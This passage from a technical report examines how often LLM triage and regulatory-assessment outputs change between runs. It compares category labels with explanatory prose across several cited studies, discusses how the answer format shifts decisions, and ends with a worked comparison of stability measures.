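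Jev's answers to four-option medical questions were also more stable than its probabilities. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), it chose the same answer in all three runs on 98.1% of 1,273 questions, but its probability for that answer was identical on only 45%. Four other decision models returned the same answers and probabilities every time, so these small shifts aren't inevitable.

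The verdicts that flipped were also in the range where Jev was least reliable. On a larger set of the chemistry answers, Rao and Callison-Burch found that 46% of Jev's verdicts were wrong when the probability was within 0.1 of 0.5, compared with less than 10% when it was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. A flip in triage may likewise mean that the model's decision is close to chance and that a person should look at the case.

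### Checking it against simulated depression scores

The second check uses a scale with several cut points. The PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire, gives a total score from 0 to 24, with five severity categories starting at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, asked four inexpensive models to fill it in as patients with 120 different demographic profiles. Each model answered 30 times per profile with each of two prompt versions, for 28,800 responses.

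In one version, two runs of the same prompt differed by only 1.80 points on average, yet they fell into different severity categories in 35.4% of pairs. In the other version, the average difference was 1.67 points, and the categories differed in 32.2% of pairs.

The cut points alone can explain figures of this size. Each category is five points wide, so if the scores are spread evenly within the categories, a one-point difference crosses a cut point one time in five, and a two-point difference two times in five. Average differences of 1.80 and 1.67 points should then change the category in about 36% and 33% of pairs, close to what Keough found. The real scores weren't spread evenly, so the match may be partly luck.

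Of the pairs in different categories, 56% were on opposite sides of 10, the score that separates watchful waiting from active treatment. That is about one in five of all pairs. One likely reason is that many scores were just below 10. Among the cisgender profiles, more than half of the scores were between 5 and 9, and the most common score was 8.

Keough also repeated twelve of the profiles at temperature 0. The share of pairs in different categories fell by 36 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, but by only 4 for GLM-4.7, which could be due to chance. Keough attributes the large drop to turning off sampling rather than to steadier judgment. Similarly, the patient in the 55/45 example gets the same level every time under greedy choice, although the decision is as close as before.

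These models were inventing patients rather than assessing real ones, and a demographic profile contains very little information about how depressed someone is. Triage notes should narrow down the answer much more, so a hospital shouldn't expect a third of its pairs to disagree.

### Whether prose escapes the problem

Free text has an advantage near a tie because the model can hedge. If levels 2 and 3 are almost equally likely, the model can write in both runs that the patient is borderline and that someone should recheck her heart rate soon, which it can't do when it must return one level.

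The wording of free text can also vary without changing the advice. Suppose the model is completing "A doctor should see her", and the next word is "promptly" with a probability of 40%, "quickly" with 35% and "tomorrow" with 25%. By the formula for pairwise disagreement, two sampled runs use different words about 66% of the time. But "promptly" and "quickly" are the same advice, so the advice differs only 37.5% of the time.

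On the other hand, prose has many more tokens at which two runs can diverge. Kasa and colleagues show that, under greedy choice, the certificate guarantees identical text only if it holds at every token. A 200-token paragraph therefore has to pass this test 200 times, compared with once for a one-token category. If each token had a 1% chance of changing, only about 13% of such paragraphs would be identical. Fu and colleagues likewise expect shorter answers to be less affected, because they have fewer tokens that can vary.

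A change in prose also affects everything after it, whereas a bare category ends the output. Kasa and colleagues had a GPT-2 model continue three prompts for 128 tokens with greedy decoding, at batch sizes of 1 and 32. In BF16, all three continuations diverged between batch sizes within 14 tokens, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens ended up different. In FP32, none diverged.

Kasa and colleagues counted differing tokens, not changes of meaning, so many of the differences could be harmless. But when a paragraph has to end with a recommendation, the model must still choose between something like "see her now" and "she can wait". A near-tie between those options can flip the advice just as it can flip a triage level. Hedged prose avoids this only because it leaves the decision to the reader.

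## Whether categories are less stable than the text around them

A fair test must compare categories and text from the same runs. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from the model, the questions or the day of the run. Few studies have recorded both, and they compare the category with different measures of the text: exact wording, quoted evidence, a similarity score, or a clinician's reading of the advice. Whether categories appear less stable depends on the measure used.

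### Exact wording

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) asked five models multiple-choice questions from eight tasks, ten times each, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. For each question, they checked whether all ten texts were identical and whether all ten chosen options matched. A program extracted the chosen option from each text, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" counted as the same answer. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still clear.

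The table shows two of the eight tasks. The navigation task, which asks whether a list of directions leads back to the starting point, has two options, and the college mathematics task has four. Each figure is the percentage of questions on which all ten runs agreed.

| Model | Navigation: same answer | Navigation: same text | College mathematics: same answer | College mathematics: same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
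| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.4 | 46.0 | 89.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0 | 86.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.4 | 64.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84.8 | 50.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Answers agreed more often than texts for every model on every task, by about 5 to 95 percentage points. Texts could not have agreed more often than answers, because ten identical texts must contain ten identical answers.

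The mathematics columns are more useful for somebody testing a triage system. GPT-4o's answer was a single letter, and it changed over ten runs on half of the questions. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs tended to agree less from run to run, in both the text and the answer, as one would expect if different working leads to different conclusions. Some of the changes may be extraction errors, though, because the program that extracted the answers relied on many hard-coded rules.

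### Labels and the evidence for them

Requiring identical wording is a harsh standard for judging whether prose is stable. Suzuki's test of commercial services allows a fairer comparison, between a category and the evidence that the model quotes for it. Each prompt contained public FDA documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement from FDA guidance. The model had to return a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a short comment explaining the label, and passages copied from the documents.

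One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level for each meter. Claude Opus 5.5 received the same documents for one device five times in a day and returned all three labels across those runs. One run returned "Satisfied" and quoted a precision study that used ten meters. Another returned "Not satisfied" and quoted a different study in the same document, which tested five meters with two replicates each. The other three returned "Cannot determine".

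Suzuki sent 70 prompts to 14 deployments, five times on each of two days. A deployment is one model reached by one route. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts had outputs that changed at least once.

| Model | Route | Label, day 1 | Cited passages, day 1 | Full text, day 1 | Label, both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Agent Platform | 0 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
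| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini API | 0 | 3 | 52 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google Agent Platform | 1 | 3 | 61 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 10 | 28 | 70 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude API | 13 | 42 | 70 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 14 | 42 | 70 | 19 |
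| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Microsoft Azure | 10 | 15 | 70 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI API | 14 | 20 | 70 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Microsoft Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 | 27 |

Twelve of the 14 deployments changed at least one label. In every deployment, the cited passages changed on at least as many prompts as the label did. Across all 980 combinations of prompt and deployment, the label changed in 10% on the first day, the cited passages in 23% and the full text in 75%.

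Passages changed more often than labels, partly because of the study's design. The prompt required the model to quote nothing when it answered "Cannot determine", and 81 of the 101 label changes on the first day involved that option, so a quotation often appeared or disappeared when the label changed. But the passages also changed in 135 of the 879 combinations where the label stayed the same. That count is probably low, because Suzuki treated two quotations as the same passage if they overlapped by even one character.

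A model can choose among only three labels but a great many passages, so the passages have more room to vary, and two different passages may support the same point. The text can look more stable than the labels when the comparison is coarser and counts only changes in which documents are cited. For both OpenAI models, by both routes, the label changed on slightly more prompts than the set of cited documents did. With GPT-6 Astra on Azure, for example, the label changed on 10 prompts and the set of documents on 7.

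Ten deployments changed a label within the first day. Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels also changed overnight, which a test confined to the first day would have missed. Its full text was more likely to differ between two runs on different days (18 to 52%) than between two runs on the same day (1 to 9%). Even the zeros in the table are weak evidence of stability, because a prompt whose label comes out differently in one run out of ten would still give five matching labels about 59% of the time.

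The gap between Claude Haiku 4.5's two routes shows mainly in its text. The difference in changed labels (4 against 0) could be chance, but the differences in changed cited passages (11 against 1) and changed full text (31 against 2) almost certainly aren't.

Suzuki repeated the test at the lowest reasoning setting on the eight deployments that allow reasoning to be reduced. The number of prompts with a changed label rose in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna, it rose from 14 to 42 through OpenAI and from 18 to 43 through Azure. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* found the opposite for most of its agents, which gave less consistent answers when they reasoned. One possible explanation is that Suzuki's output format put the label first, so without reasoning the model had to choose a label before writing anything about the documents.

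GPT-6 Luna without reasoning is also the only case in which the label was as unstable as the passages cited as evidence for it. The passages changed on 42 prompts by each route, and on Azure the label changed on 43. Some of these changes occurred because the model hit its output limit and gave no answer, which happened on 53 of 1,400 calls.

Shorter prompts made the labels more stable, more so than the text. When Suzuki replaced whole documents with the six most relevant passages and ran GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI, the model's label changed between runs on 7 of 49 prompts and its cited passages changed on 30.

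### The same order with sampling off

Most of those services were sampling, so random draws could explain much of the variation. Suzuki's test with batch invariance on and off rules that out, because its open-weight models used greedy decoding. With batch invariance off, Gemma 4 31B changed its label on 5 of the 70 prompts, its cited passages on 8 and its full text on 58. Qwen3-32B, tested on the 57 prompts short enough for it, changed its label on 4, its cited passages on 24 and its full text on 50. Turning batch invariance on removed all this variation but made the Gemma test take 18% longer.

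A system that also looks things up needs stable retrieval as well as stable model output, so Suzuki, whose employer sells such a system, tested its complete pipeline. The pipeline reads PDFs, including scanned pages, splits them into passages, finds the six that best match a requirement, and passes them to Gemma 4 31B. It produced 776 assessments from 337 PDFs. Suzuki then repeated the whole process from an empty database, interrupted it, reversed the order of the documents, processed up to 16 items at a time, moved it to another machine with the same type of GPU, and ran it on a later day. Every label, comment and intermediate result was identical.

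Switching off batch invariance in the step that reads scanned pages changed the extracted text of 13 of 42 documents. Similarly, a hospital triage tool that retrieves old records could give the model a different prompt even though the patient's file hasn't changed. Variation also returned when the server could process only about 4,000 tokens of prompts per step instead of 16,600. With eight items processed at a time, the model's raw output differed from the original on 114 items in one run and 122 in another, and the labels differed on 6 and 8 items, respectively.

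### Two triage tools

In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) recorded categories and text from triage itself. They compared two tools that question a patient and then produce an ESI level, advice on where to seek care, a diagnosis, and a summary for the clinician. In the prompted tool, GPT-5.2 does all of this. In the rule-augmented tool, a statistical model calculates the ESI level from the patient's age, sex, medical history and symptoms, and a language model writes the text.

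They wrote 40 cases from US hospital records and ran each one 20 times through both tools, with a language model playing the patient. For the categories, they report modal consistency, the share of a case's runs that return its most frequent category. For the diagnoses, they report cosine similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

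| Output | Measure | Prompted tool | Rule-augmented tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI level | Modal consistency | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Advice on where to seek care | Modal consistency | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Main diagnosis | Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Main and alternative diagnoses | Cosine similarity | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The 1.00 was guaranteed because the statistical model received the same patient data in every run and nothing in the conversation could affect its result.

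The rule-augmented tool was also the less safe of the two. In a separate comparison with the levels nurses had recorded for 10,030 patients, it under-triaged 29.8%, while the prompted tool under-triaged 13.1%. The rule-augmented tool assigned level 3 or a less urgent level to 45% of the patients nurses had put at level 1. Some of these disagreements may not be errors, because the nurses had seen the patients and their vital signs and the tools had not. But Heerschap and colleagues had fitted the statistical model to the same 10,030 records, which should have made it look better than it would on new patients.

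The fairest comparison in the table is between the prompted tool's two categories, ESI level and advice, because they came from the same runs, had five options each, and were scored with the same measure. The ESI level scored 0.85 and the advice 0.95. A likely reason is that patients at levels 2 and 3 can both be told to seek emergency care, so many flips between those levels would leave the advice unchanged. Part of the variation in the ESI level may also come from the simulated patient, whose answers could differ from one run to the next.

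### Why 0.85 and 0.96 can't be ranked

The prompted tool's stability scores for ESI level (0.85) and diagnosis (0.96) are on different scales, so we can't conclude from them that the ESI level was less stable.

The same outputs can get different stability scores depending on the measure. Suppose that 17 of a patient's 20 runs return level 2 and 3 return level 3. Modal consistency is 17/20, or 0.85. The share of pairs of runs that agree is 139/190, or 0.73. A third measure could give partial credit for a near miss, as cosine similarity does. Levels 2 and 3 are one step apart on a scale with four steps, so a pair that disagrees might score 0.75 instead of 0, which would raise the average across all pairs to 0.93.

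The low ends of the scales differ too. If every run of a case gives one of two levels, its modal consistency can't fall below 0.50, even if the model picks between them at random. The lowest cosine seen in practice depends on the embedding model and the kind of text.

In *Examiner stratification reveals clinically relevant variability in large language model answers*, Alqahtani, Algarni and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 50 patients' questions about root canal treatment, six times each, a day apart. The median cosine similarity between repeated answers was 0.63 for GPT-4o, 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Flash. If similarity scores were comparable across the two studies, these answers would be far less stable than the diagnoses in the triage study. Yet when the researchers read the repeated answers, they found the same recommendations and safety guidance each time.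 The texts they compared were whole answers, not short diagnoses. Gemini also scored highest even though it reworded its answers the most.

A high score doesn't prove that two sentences mean the same thing, either. The crudest way to turn a sentence into a vector is to count its words. By that method, "She should go to an emergency department tonight" and "She should not go to an emergency department tonight" have a cosine of 0.94, because they share eight words and differ by one. "She needs to be seen at a hospital this evening" means much the same as the first sentence, but its cosine with that sentence is only 0.22.

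Modern embedding models are much better than word counts at recognizing a paraphrase. A tester should check how much weight a particular model gives to "not" before relying on its scores. A few dozen pairs of opposite recommendations would be enough to expose a serious problem.

An embedding model can also place texts about different conditions too close together. Heerschap and colleagues used one trained on clinical text to match patients' complaints to standard categories while preparing their cases. It put complaints about other parts of the body in the back-pain category, and the researchers had to add keyword rules to move some of them to categories such as chest pain, abdominal pain and headache. Another embedding model might have separated these complaints better, but confusing chest pain with back pain is a very serious error in triage.

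Their other results suggest that the prompted tool's diagnoses did change in ways that matter. In a separate test, they ran four cases of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, 20 times each. The tool named pulmonary embolism as the main diagnosis in 44 of the 80 runs. If it had been consistent on each case, the total would have been a multiple of 20, so it must have named the clot in some runs but not others for at least one case. The totals for stroke (63 of 80) and heart attack (58 of 80) aren't multiples of 20 either.

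### When clinicians compare the prose

Clinicians can read both answers instead of relying on a similarity score. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Large language models for late-life depression*. They asked three consumer chatbots 30 questions that an older person or a caregiver might ask, some of them describing emergencies, in early July 2026 and again about ten days later. Psychiatrists first rated every answer without knowing which chatbot or round it came from. The study then compared the two answers to each question by what each would probably lead the reader to do, ignoring differences in wording.

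| Pairs of answers, of 30 | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) | Gemini (3.5 Flash) | Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same interpretation, urgency and main advice | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Differences unlikely to change what the reader does | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Differences that could change what the reader does | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Contradictory advice | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Major change in urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In 16 of the 90 pairs, the prose changed enough to affect what someone might do. In 7, the urgency moved by at least two of five levels, or switched between emergency assessment and routine or home care. These shifts occurred even though none of the chatbots had to pick a level from a list. The psychiatrists judged the urgency from ordinary paragraphs.

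Some of the changes may be due to silent updates during the ten days between runs, and two runs will miss many of the cases that would flip in ten runs. Even so, the answers varied much more in substance than in Alqahtani and colleagues' study. The questions probably explain some of the difference. The dental prompt told the chatbots not to give a diagnosis or treatment plan, which left few decisions to change, whereas a third of the depression questions called for immediate emergency or crisis assessment.

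### The claim in its three senses

Categories don't change more often than the exact wording of the prose around them. In Suzuki's test, they also didn't change more often than the cited evidence in any deployment at its default reasoning setting. Nobody has yet settled whether the decision itself changes more often when a model gives it as a category than in free text. Xiao and colleagues found major changes of urgency in 7 of 90 pairs of free-text answers, but they didn't also ask the chatbots for a bare triage level, so there's no flip rate to compare with that figure. Settling this would require giving the same cases to the same model in both forms.

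The claim that a change of category matters more has better support, at least on average. On Suzuki's first day, the text changed in 731 combinations of prompt and deployment, and the label changed in 101 of those. A change of label changes the verdict by definition, but about six in seven of the changes in text did not. There are exceptions, such as the major changes of urgency in the answers about depression.

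None of these studies tested whether people notice a changed category less easily than changed prose. The glucose meter example suggests that an explanation may not help them much to notice a changed category. The reason given for "Satisfied" was that ten meters met the minimum, and the reason given for "Not satisfied" was that there were too few measurements. A reader who saw only one label and its explanation would have had little reason to suspect that another run gave the opposite label. The quotations are more useful, because a reader can look them up and see which study the label is based on.

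## Choosing between a forced choice and a free-text answer

Several researchers have given the same triage cases to the same models with and without a fixed list of options. Most of them were studying accuracy rather than stability. Their results show that the answer format can change the decision, which is a different effect from variation between runs.

A model might recommend the emergency department in 10% of runs when it must choose from a list, and in 90% of runs when it answers in its own words. Two runs in the same format would disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) in either format, so the formats are equally stable. But a forced-choice run and a free-text run would disagree 82% of the time. Repeating runs in one format measures only repeatability, so it can't reveal this difference. To find it, a tester has to change the format, which tests reproducibility.

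### A test of ChatGPT Health with four options

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and lab results. They also varied the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether the case included a misleading remark about the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. Running each of the 60 cases under all 16 combinations gave 960 responses.

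The prompt asked for an explanation of up to 150 words, then one letter, then a confidence score. The letter A meant monitoring at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. A model that would normally ask questions first had to choose a letter without asking them.

Three physicians set the correct triage levels and accepted two neighboring levels for half of the vignettes. D was the only correct answer for four vignettes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of its 64 responses to those four (51.6%) by choosing C, a less urgent level. For patients who could safely stay at home, 64.8% of its responses recommended more urgent care than they needed.

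The 51.6% figure comes from two illnesses. Asthma attacks account for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounts for the other 5. In an additional test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency room in all 128 responses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each condition once, so they couldn't separate the effect of a condition from variation between runs. For the ketoacidosis patient with lab results, ChatGPT Health chose D 11 times and C 5 times. Four of the five Cs were for a Black patient, but with eight responses per group, a gap this large would arise by chance about 28% of the time. A model close to a tie between C and D could produce the same split with no change in the prompt.

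The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that a reviewer objected to the forced choice, suspecting that the model might hedge more if it could answer openly. The reviewer suggested collecting free-text answers and mapping them to levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format makes the scoring reproducible, and they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. OpenAI objected more broadly, telling Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

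### The same cases without the list

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewer's suspicion in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The first version, from March 2026, used 17 scenarios of their own. For one, an asthma attack, they collected 25 answers per format from each of five models. The table shows how many of the 25 recommended emergency care, the correct answer.

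| Model | Forced choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care when it had to choose from a list of answers, and always did when it answered in free text. Repeated runs in only one format would have shown no change in whether it recommended emergency care.

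GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also varied from run to run in the forced choice. On whether the patient needed emergency care, 28% of GPT-5.2's pairs of answers and 38% of Gemini 3 Flash's disagreed, while no pairs from either model disagreed in free text. For this patient, then, the decision was less stable in the forced choice than in free text for two of the five models, and equally stable for the other three. This is a single case, though, which the researchers chose because ChatGPT Health had failed on asthma.

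The wording of the case also changed the model's recommendation. In a smaller test with forced choice throughout, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for the asthma patient in all five runs with structured notes, in none with a realistic message from the patient, and in all five with a shorter message.

Across all 17 scenarios the difference was much smaller. The five models were right 63.6% of the time with the constrained format and 70.1% of the time with natural messages and free text. Language models had generated the scenarios under a physician's direction, and other language models judged the free-text answers. The natural condition also dropped the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), so the list may not have caused the whole difference. The study did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

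In October 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a larger study, and its overall result went in the opposite direction. They ran Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 vignettes through six models, changing the patient's wording and the answer format separately. Two language models again judged the free-text answers.

| Wording of the case | Answer format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
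|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With the original wording, removing the list of options made almost no difference to overall accuracy. With the patient's message, free-text answers were 5.7 points less accurate than single-letter answers. On the four emergencies, free text looked far worse with either wording, which is the opposite of the asthma result in March.

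Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation generally corrects triage failures. They also changed their paper's title, which had attributed the failures to "evaluation format, not model capability". The narrower claim that the measured failure rate depends heavily on the format has good support. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either version.

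### Why the direction varies

The effect of giving a model a list of answers depends partly on the model and partly on the list. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to three small open-weight models with greedy decoding, so sampling could not explain any differences. With patients' messages, Gemma 3 4B was right on 55.0% of vignettes with the list and 71.7% in free text. Gemma 3 12B did worse in free text, falling from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen3-8B also did worse in free text, but the difference could be due to chance.

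Gemma 3 4B scored lower on the forced choice mostly because of how the options were assigned to letters. In each of the 14 vignettes that it got right only in free text, it had chosen B from the list when the answer was C. When the researchers tried the other 23 orders of the same four options, its average accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. Its choice of letter changed as the options moved, so it had no general preference for B. Reordering barely affected the two larger models, so the gaps between their forced-choice and free-text scores must have another cause.

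The researchers also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. A simple classifier could separate emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats using activations from the patient's message. The same kind of classifier did worse with activations from the last token before the answer, and for Qwen3-8B it did no better than guessing. That drop also occurred with free text, so it can't by itself explain the gap between formats. Most of the activity behind the choice of letter came from features that responded to the list of options rather than to the patient. This suggests that the list affects the model when it selects an answer, not when it reads the case. However, directly altering some of these features changed at most 2 of 60 answers, so the cause is still unknown.

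A hospital therefore cannot predict the direction of the effect from another model's results. It can learn little about a product from a test that used a different format, and even reordering the options requires a new test.

### Prose still has to become an action

A free-text answer has no category until a reader assigns one. In the October study, the judges had given a C to every free-text answer that counted as under-triage on the four emergencies. For the ketoacidosis patient without lab results, the usual advice was to check his glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they scored "get seen today" as C. But a patient with no meter who followed the full advice would go straight to the emergency department.

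Fraile Navarro and colleagues attribute much of the gap to this conversion. They acknowledge that their design can't measure how much, because the model gave a new answer in each format and its advice may have differed.

Judges can also interpret the same free-text answer differently. When six models answered the original version of that ketoacidosis case in free text, one judge counted 1 of the 6 answers as sending the patient to the emergency department, and the other counted 5. Over all four emergencies in that format, the under-triage rate was 46% according to one judge and 25% according to the other. Across the study, the two judges disagreed on 11.5% of answers.

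Using human readers would not remove the problem. A clinician audited a sample of the answers, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, and rated the advice safe in 20 of 23. In a second review of contested answers, the level the clinician thought appropriate fell within the official range less than half the time. The clinician also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. With only one auditor, we can't tell whether the clinician's standard or the official one was unusual.

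Many of the free-text answers contained no final decision. By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 answers to patients' messages made emergency care conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and the model could then give a final decision. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore propose a test with scripted replies, which would answer the model's questions without the variation that a simulated patient would add.

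In Xiao and colleagues' study of questions about depression, 2.2 to 5.6% of each chatbot's answers contained no explicit triage advice. For questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports 1.3 to 4.0%. Software that acts on free-text answers needs a rule for these cases, and sending them to a nurse is safer than assigning a default triage level.

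### Four ways to ask for the answer

In a **category-only** format, the model returns a level and nothing else. Running it many times takes little compute, and the output needs no second reader. A decision model also works this way. The single-letter format was the most accurate of the four in the October study, but its prompt changed the patient's wording as well as dropping the explanation, so we can't attribute the accuracy to the shorter answer. The format also gives the nurse no explanation to check.

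When the model gives the category before the explanation, the explanation can't influence the choice and will tend to justify whichever category the model chose. The order matters less if the model reasons at length before its visible answer, because that reasoning can still influence the choice. The order probably matters most when reasoning is reduced or turned off, as with GPT-6 Luna in Suzuki's test.

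When the model explains its reasoning before choosing a category, the explanation can affect the level it chooses, for better or worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues used this order. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models an extended set of 78 of Ramaswamy's vignettes, first with the same format and then with the explanation limited to two or three sentences. The limit raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 59.0% to 74.4% and lowered DeepSeek-R1 7B's from 50.0% to 29.5%. The other two models lost less than four points. More reasoning doesn't always help. In a single run by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 got three more of the 60 vignettes right with extended reasoning off than on, a difference small enough to be chance.

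A second model, a set of rules or a person can convert a free-text answer into a level afterwards. This keeps the conditions and warnings that a single letter would lose, but it adds another source of variation. A second model that samples its answers may classify the same borderline paragraph as level 2 in one run and level 3 in the next. Fixed rules would classify the same text the same way every time, but they might still classify two paraphrases differently.

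An extra option such as "needs more information" would let the classifier record that its answer depends on missing information. It would also add another label that answers can switch to or from, and in Suzuki's test, most label changes involved "Cannot determine". The hospital would have to decide what happens to a patient who gets that label, and how soon.

For software that puts patients in a queue, the best default is probably to ask the model for its reason and then the category. This gives the software a category without a second reader having to interpret the text, and the explanation can influence the category because the model writes it first. The argument for this order rests mostly on how models generate text, since none of these studies swapped the order and repeated the runs. A hospital should test both orders on its own cases before choosing one.

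### Labels that contradict their explanations

When a system returns both a level and an explanation, the two can conflict, as they arguably do in several responses in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement. ChatGPT Health told one asthma patient that the condition "is unstable and needs prompt treatment", then chose a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It told a diabetic patient that her results were most consistent with early or mild ketoacidosis and chose the same level, although Ramaswamy and colleagues consider ketoacidosis an emergency by definition.

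Simple rules can catch the mismatch in the ketoacidosis example. The hospital lists diagnoses and instructions that require a minimum urgency level, such as "ketoacidosis" or "go to the emergency room now", and the software flags any explanation that contains one of them when the chosen level is below that minimum. The rules have to handle negation and conditions, so that the software doesn't flag "This is not ketoacidosis" or "go to the emergency room if you start vomiting".

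Finding subtler conflicts between the level and the explanation requires reading the explanation. One method is to hide the original level, ask a clinician or a second model to assign one from the explanation alone, and flag the case if the two levels fall on opposite sides of an action threshold. The original level is hidden because a reader who sees it may just agree with it.

Marimuthu and colleagues automated a more direct version, using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each explanation logically supported its level. It rated the explanation as supportive in 52.6% of ChatGPT Health's responses and 34.6% of DeepSeek-R1 7B's. If those figures were right, nearly half of ChatGPT Health's explanations would fail to support its decisions, even though 84.6% of the decisions were correct. The judge may well have been too strict or unreliable. The examples that Marimuthu and colleagues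 give in its defense involve invented facts, not contradictions, and they plan to try stronger judges.

Even a fairly good judge raises many false alarms when contradictions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses contradict themselves, and the judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 116 responses, and only 18 of them would be real contradictions. A hospital should therefore measure a judge's error rates on cases that clinicians have labeled before using it to send work to nurses.

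The model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79.3% when its answer was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared responses to the same vignette, confidence no longer predicted which were correct.

An explanation can also support its level and still rest on a false claim. Mistral 7B told a healthy 29-year-old man that a clotting test in his bloodwork was elevated, although his message mentioned no such result. Comparing the explanation with the level would not reveal this error, so the reader also needs to check the explanation against the patient's notes.

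## Choosing measures of stability

Suppose a hospital runs a triage model four times on the notes for each of five patients. Depending on the measure, the hospital could describe the same 20 outputs as 40% or 80% stable.

| Patient | ESI levels | All runs agree | Modal consistency | Pairwise disagreement | Entropy (bits) | Runs on both sides of the 2/3 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | No |
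| B | 2, 2, 2, 3 | No | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 | Yes |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | No | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Yes |
| D | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | No |
| E | 3, 3, 5, 3 | No | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 | No |
| All five | | 40% | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 40% |

### Counting the patients whose level changes

Total agreement over N runs is the share of patients whose runs all return the same level:

total agreement = patients with N identical levels / all patients

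Only A and D qualify, so total agreement is 2/5, or 40%. The flip rate is the remaining 60%.

Both figures depend on N, because every extra run is another chance to see a difference. If each run has a 90% chance of returning level 2 and a 10% chance of returning level 3, the probability that all N runs agree is 0.9^N + 0.1^N. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives this as 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. In one of that study's tasks, which involved faulty financial records, GPT-OSS 20B and Claude Sonnet 4 each repeated their decisions across all runs in 84% of 50 cases. But GPT-OSS had eight runs per case and Sonnet had three, so GPT-OSS was probably more stable.

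The flip rate also counts B, C and E equally, although B changed once, C split evenly, and E jumped two levels.

### Measuring how divided the runs are

The formula for modal consistency, the measure used for the two triage tools, is:

modal consistency = n_max / N

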